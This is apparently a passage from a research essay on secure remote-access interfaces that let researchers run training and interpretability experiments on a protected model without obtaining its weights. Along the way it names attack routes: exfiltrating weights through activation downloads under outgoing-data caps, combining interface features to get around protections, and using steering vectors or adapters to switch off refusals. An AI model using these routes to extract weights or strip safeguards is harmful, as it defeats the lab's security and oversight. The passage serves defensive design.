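The operator should keep each entry on the list narrow. Hydra, a tool that assembles Python programs from configuration files, has a similar feature. Its *Execution whitelist* warns that approving a function means trusting everything it can do with the arguments it receives, and recommends narrow functions. An entry for Muon should accept a learning rate, a momentum and a number of rounds. An entry that loaded an optimizer from any file the user named would approve every possible program in advance. *Execution whitelist* also advises against relying on a list of forbidden functions, because nobody can be sure the list is complete.

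Review takes time, so a researcher can't run a new optimizer on the protected model the same day. Most new optimizers fail on small models that need no protection, so the delay affects only the rest. An operator could shorten it by letting users build optimizers from a few permitted operations, such as averages and matrix products. But some optimizers leave more information about the gradients in the adapter than others, so an operator that allowed this should keep the adapters on the server.

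### Old checkpoints and related models

The interface can offer more base models without a new kind of call. The user's program names a checkpoint or a smaller relative of the protected model, then trains an adapter on it, samples from it or reads its logprobs as usual. Researchers can then study how a trait develops over a reinforcement learning run, how the amount of pretraining changes the benefit of later training, and whether models become harder to monitor as they predict text better. Proxy models also become easier to check, because a researcher can run the same experiment on five sizes of model by changing one line of code. The interface can also offer models that a small team has converted to a new architecture or rounded to 4 bits.

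Disk storage costs much less than processor memory. Twenty checkpoints of a model the size of Inkling take up 39 terabytes, which fits on ordinary disks, but keeping all of them ready for use would require 488 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The operator would have to load most of them on request, perhaps one per night, and fewer users would share each one.

Early checkpoints can also be more dangerous to talk to than the finished model, since they may not have learned to refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use such a model for help with a cyberattack. This wouldn't leak the weights, but the lab still needs to log and monitor the conversations, and it may want to give fewer people access to these checkpoints than to the other models it offers.

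### Pruning, editing and quantization as jobs

The usual methods for changing finished weights read the matrices that they change, but the person who orders the change doesn't have to. For quantization, a user could send the name of a method, a number format and some sample texts. The server would round the model, store the result as a new base model, and return its name with one score per matrix:

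$$e = \frac{\lVert \Delta X \rVert^2}{\lVert WX \rVert^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change to the matrix $W$, and $X$ holds the inputs that reach $W$ on the sample texts. A score of 0.01 means the total squared change in the matrix's outputs was 1% of their total squared size. A model with 100 layers and seven matrices per layer would return 700 scores. If 699 are near 0.01 and one is 0.6, the researcher knows which matrix failed, which they might never learn from text and logprobs alone. The same job could prune weights if the researcher specified the share to remove instead of the number format.

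If GPTQ's running time grows in proportion to a model's size, compressing Inkling would take about 22 hours on one processor. Memory is the larger problem, because every compressed version needs its own, about 0.55 terabytes for Inkling at 4 bits.

Editing takes fewer resources to host. The user would send a sentence, its subject and the new answer, and the server would run ROME. Because a ROME edit has rank one, the server can store it as a tiny adapter, and any number of edited versions can share the base model. The server could also return the results of ROME's search for where the model recalls the fact. For a 100-layer model and a 20-token prompt, these results would be 2,000 numbers, or 4 kilobytes. Together, the edits and search results would give researchers back most of what they lose when they can't run ROME themselves.

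One score reveals little about a weight matrix, but many scores about parts the user picks can reveal much more. The operator should decide which scores a job returns and limit how often each user can run it. The operator also has to maintain this code, and someone has to write and review a new job for each new compression method.

### How NNsight runs experiments beside a model

Support for reading and changing activations is harder to add safely, because researchers want to do so many different things with them. The most developed attempt at general access combines NNsight, an open-source Python library, with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs NNsight experiments on large models. The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF to help academics study open models that are too big for their own computers. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues,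 2024) reports a survey of 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, although much better open models existed.

In the design that they describe, an experiment goes through these steps:

1. The researcher writes code in the style of PyTorch inside a marked block. The code doesn't run immediately. NNsight records each operation and builds a graph of them.
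2. The graph has two kinds of connection to the model. "Getters" carry a value from the model into the researcher's operations, and "setters" put a result back into the model.
3. NNsight converts the graph into a text file in the JSON format and sends it to NDIF along with the prompt.
4. NDIF passes the graph to the machines where the model is already loaded. If the model is spread over several processors, each of them receives the whole graph but handles only its own slice of the weights.
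5. The model processes the prompt, and the server carries out the researcher's operations at the right points along the way.
6. The server sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

In one example, the researcher sets three neurons in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 and gives the model the words "The truth is the". The change makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth". The request contains one setter and one saved output, and takes three lines of code.

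The combined graph must not contain a loop. A researcher can use a value from layer 12 to change layer 20, but not the reverse in the same pass, because layer 12 has already finished. Within that limit, NNsight covers all 217 basic PyTorch operations on arrays of numbers, and researchers can use them to calculate gradients or even write training loops.

A graph of named operations is easier to check than a program. It also lets several users share one loaded model, with each user's changes affecting only their own request. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal Anthropic system that let researchers attach arbitrary code to a model. Sharing a model would have been unsafe there, so each user needed a separate copy.

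NDIF serves models that anyone can download, so it was not designed to hide weights. Its users can read a model's parameters as well as its activations, though they work on a copy. A lab with a protected model would have to remove access to the parameters and restrict what users can save. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could do this, and have published the server's code. Other groups can already run the design. *eDIF* (2025) describes a compatible European service that runs on workstation processors and handles requests in the order they arrive.

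NNsight has since moved away from the restricted graph. According to the guide for versions 0.5 and later, it compiles the researcher's block and runs it as real Python in a separate thread, which pauses whenever it needs a value the model hasn't produced yet. In January 2026, Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) changed remote requests to carry the user's functions as source code and added a way to send the user's own modules with them. By November, NNsight described its blocks as "ordinary Python". Researchers can now use loops and conditions normally, but the server's safety depends on how well it can confine a Python program, which is much harder than checking a list of named operations.

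### The dispute over hooks

A hook is code that reads or changes activations at a chosen point in a model. In October 2025, researchers discussing Redwood Research's essay on Tinker debated whether an interface like Tinker should accept hooks from users.

Supporters thought a very small extension would be enough, because most current work on frontier models only saves the residual stream or adds a vector to it, and the calculation inside a hook is usually trivial. They pointed to NNsight as a working example. Its engineers reportedly saw little risk of malicious code because they allowed only simple operations.

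The sceptics had three worries about hooks. First, if a hook ran on the user's computer, the server would have to stop mid-computation and wait for the answer. Second, each new feature would complicate the interface, and several together might let a user get around a protection that held for each of them separately. Third, Tinker runs almost none of its users' code, so even restricted hooks would give attackers far more to work with. Someone who argued that hooks could be made workable accepted this last point and thought hooks might not be worth the risk.

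If a hook runs on the researcher's computer and changes one layer at every token, a network round trip of 50 milliseconds adds 25 seconds to a 500-token answer, and other users' requests in the same batch may have to wait too. This delay is easy to remove by running the hook on the server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, which sends activations to the user's computer and back. The two were about equally fast for ordinary use, but NDIF was much faster when the researcher changed activations, because it did the calculation beside the model and returned only the final measurement.

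Interactions between features are a more serious problem. A daily limit on saved activations does little good if another call allows unlimited downloads of adapters. If a lab logs the prompt and the answer but not the steering vector that someone added at layer 40, a reviewer can't tell why the model behaved as it did or repeat the request. A steering vector can also switch off a model's refusals, although a Tinker user could already do that with an adapter.

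The supporters were right that a few simple operations are enough for most finished methods. But NNsight now runs Python, so it is no longer good evidence that a server can accept hooks safely. The supporters' argument justifies only a fixed menu of operations that the operator writes and the user configures.

### A fixed menu for activations

Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, built a system that is close to such a menu. They surveyed 20 interpretability methods that run while a model generates text, and found that four choices describe how each one connects to the model:

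- whether it reads a value, writes one, or writes only under some condition
- what the condition is
- which of eight places within a layer it uses
- which layers it uses

Fifteen ready-made pieces of code cover the calculations in all 20 methods. One method makes a model refuse harmful requests. It compares the activation $h_{12}$ at layer 12 with a condition vector $c$, and adds a refusal vector $r$ at later layers if the two are similar enough:

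$$\text{if } \cos(h_{12}, c) > \theta, \quad h_l \leftarrow h_l + r \quad \text{for } l = 15, \dots, 23$$

To run this, a user would need to send only two vectors, the threshold $\theta$, and the layer numbers. The server marks which requests in a batch each method may modify, so different users can run different methods on the same model at the same time.

These methods slow the server down very little, by an average of 1.8% across nine methods and four models with 8 to 123 billion parameters. Steering one layer of Llama 3.1 8B added 1.2% to the time per token, compared with 154% for NNsight, which can't use some of the usual optimizations. A research team might accept NNsight's delay for a short experiment, but a lab serving hundreds of researchers from the same machines probably wouldn't.

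Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use more resources. One SAE added 3% to 9% to the time per token, and SAEs on five layers added 14% to 43%. They also take memory that the server would otherwise use for requests, so with five SAEs on a 70-billion-parameter model, it ran about 35 requests at once instead of 50. Blum and colleagues found a way to switch the SAEs off and recover that memory without restarting the server, so an operator could load them only when somebody needs them.

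The menu includes attention patterns, although fast servers normally calculate these piece by piece and never store them. The system keeps only the scores above a threshold. Each token's scores add up to 1, so with a threshold of 0.01 the system keeps at most 100 scores per token, however long the text is. On long inputs, this slowed the server by about 5%, compared with 20% for calculating the scores a second time.

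OrigaMI was designed for speed and convenience, so a lab would have to change it before using it to protect weights. The lab would have to remove support for custom code from developers, which OrigaMI doesn't fully check, and strictly separate the memory of different methods, which it doesn't do now. Labs already have some relevant experience. Blum and colleagues cite probes that Google uses to detect misuse of Gemini, and Anthropic's tests of probes on production traffic, so both companies have already had to run code like this beside their models.

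Methods based on gradients need a separate call. For gradient attribution, the user would send a prompt and two possible answers, and the server would run a backward pass and return one importance score per token. A 1,000-token prompt gives 1,000 scores, or 2 kilobytes. This call deserves priority, since gradients were the only kind of internal access that helped consistently in Zhong and colleagues' tests. The operator could offer influence functions in the same way. Circuit tracing would take the most work to support, because the operator would have to train a transcoder for each model and maintain the tracing code, but the server would return only a small graph of features.

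### How much data has to leave the server

If each activation in a model's residual stream has 10,000 numbers and the server stores each number in two bytes, one activation takes up 20 kilobytes.

| What leaves the server | Size |
|---|---|
| One million activations, to train a probe | 20 GB |
| 500 million activations, to train an SAE | 10 TB |
| A finished SAE with 100,000 features | 4 GB |
| A probe's scores on one million tokens | 2 MB |
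| A finished linear probe, or a steering vector | 20 KB |
| The accuracy of a probe at each of 100 layers | 200 bytes |

Inkling's weights take up 1.95 terabytes at 16 bits, so the activations for one SAE are about five times as large as the whole model. If researchers regularly downloaded that much, a thief could take the weights without creating unusual traffic. The finished probe is a million times smaller than the data needed to train it. The researcher doesn't need to download the probe either, because the server can store it under a name and apply it on request.

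In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) proposed using this difference as a defence. If legitimate work needs only small downloads, an operator can limit users' combined downloads so tightly that copying a very large model would take many months, making an attempt easy to notice. At a total of 10 gigabytes a day, copying Inkling's weights would take 195 days at 16 bits, but only 55 days if the thief first rounded them to 4 bits. At 1 gigabyte a day, copying the 4-bit version would take about a year and a half. That limit would allow 50,000 probes a day, while one download of a million activations would use the full allowance for 20 days.

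Reinforcement learning doesn't fit within such a limit. If each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had 5,000 tokens, and the server returned eight bytes for each token and its logprob, the run would send out 212 gigabytes. Three such runs would send out more data than Inkling's weights contain at 4 bits. A lab could run its researchers' programs inside its own network and apply the strict limit where data leaves that network. Adapters would also have to stay inside, since a rank-32 adapter for Inkling is about 30 gigabytes.

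An operator has to consider what an output contains as well as how large it is, because logprobs, gradients and activations can all reveal parts of a model. Charnock and colleagues note that logprobs alone can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. In principle, cryptography and sealed hardware could let outsiders run deeper checks without seeing sensitive information, but Charnock and colleagues say these tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large computations. For now, they recommend ordinary safeguards such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what a task requires, and logs of what each person did.

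The server should therefore do every calculation that needs per-token activations. It should collect and average them, train probes and SAEs, add steering vectors and compute scores. The researcher's program can choose the texts, labels and layers, read the scores and decide what to try next. This still allows a fair amount of exploration. Someone who doesn't know where a model represents dishonesty can ask for a probe at every layer and get back 100 accuracies. But researchers couldn't search the raw activations for patterns nobody has thought to measure, and would have to do that on a proxy model.

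### A rule for accepting or refusing an extension

An operator should accept an extension if it meets four conditions:

1. The user sends only data, names and settings. All the code that runs beside the weights is the operator's own, and someone has reviewed it.
2. The results can't be used to rebuild a useful part of the model, even if every user combined everything they received for as long as the model needs protection.
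3. The operation affects only the user's own requests and copies, and the log contains enough detail to repeat it.
4. The extension lets a significant number of people or agents give up direct access to the weights.

The second condition has to cover the whole interface, so a new call should share one outgoing limit with the existing calls, and the operator should check it in combination with them. If an extension fails one of the first two conditions, the operator can often redesign it as a job with a smaller output, as with probes. If that isn't possible, the work should be done on a proxy model or by the few people who have the weights.

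The fourth condition exists because every extension needs maintenance and could contain a mistake. If three trusted specialists do circuit tracing on the newest model, giving them direct access may be safer than maintaining a complicated service for them. A service is clearly better when 50 researchers want to train probes.

| Extension | Excluded studies that it admits | Decision |
|---|---|---|
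| Full-weight training | Reward-seeking in o3 checkpoints, large supervised studies, unlearning with all the weights | Accept, if checkpoints stay on the server |
| Approved optimizers | Known optimizers on adapters, fine-tuning of Muon-trained models | Accept |
| Old, smaller and converted models | Development of traits during training, monitorability, repair of new architectures with adapters | Accept, with closer monitoring of models that don't refuse |
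| Pruning and quantization jobs | Tests of compressed models, search for the layer that failed | Accept for established methods |
| Editing jobs | ROME edits, studies of where a model stores facts | Accept, if enough researchers want them |
| Activation jobs from a fixed menu | Probes, SAEs, logit lens, steering | Accept |
| Gradient scores | Gradient attribution, influence functions | Accept, with limits on the number of scores |
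| Circuit tracing as a job | Circuit tracing on the newest model | Accept only if many researchers need it |
| Bulk download of activations | Open-ended study of activations, SAE training on the user's machine | Refuse |
| Download of decomposed weights | Parameter decomposition of the whole model | Refuse |
| Users' own code beside the weights | New architectures, untested optimizers and number formats, new interpretability methods | Refuse |
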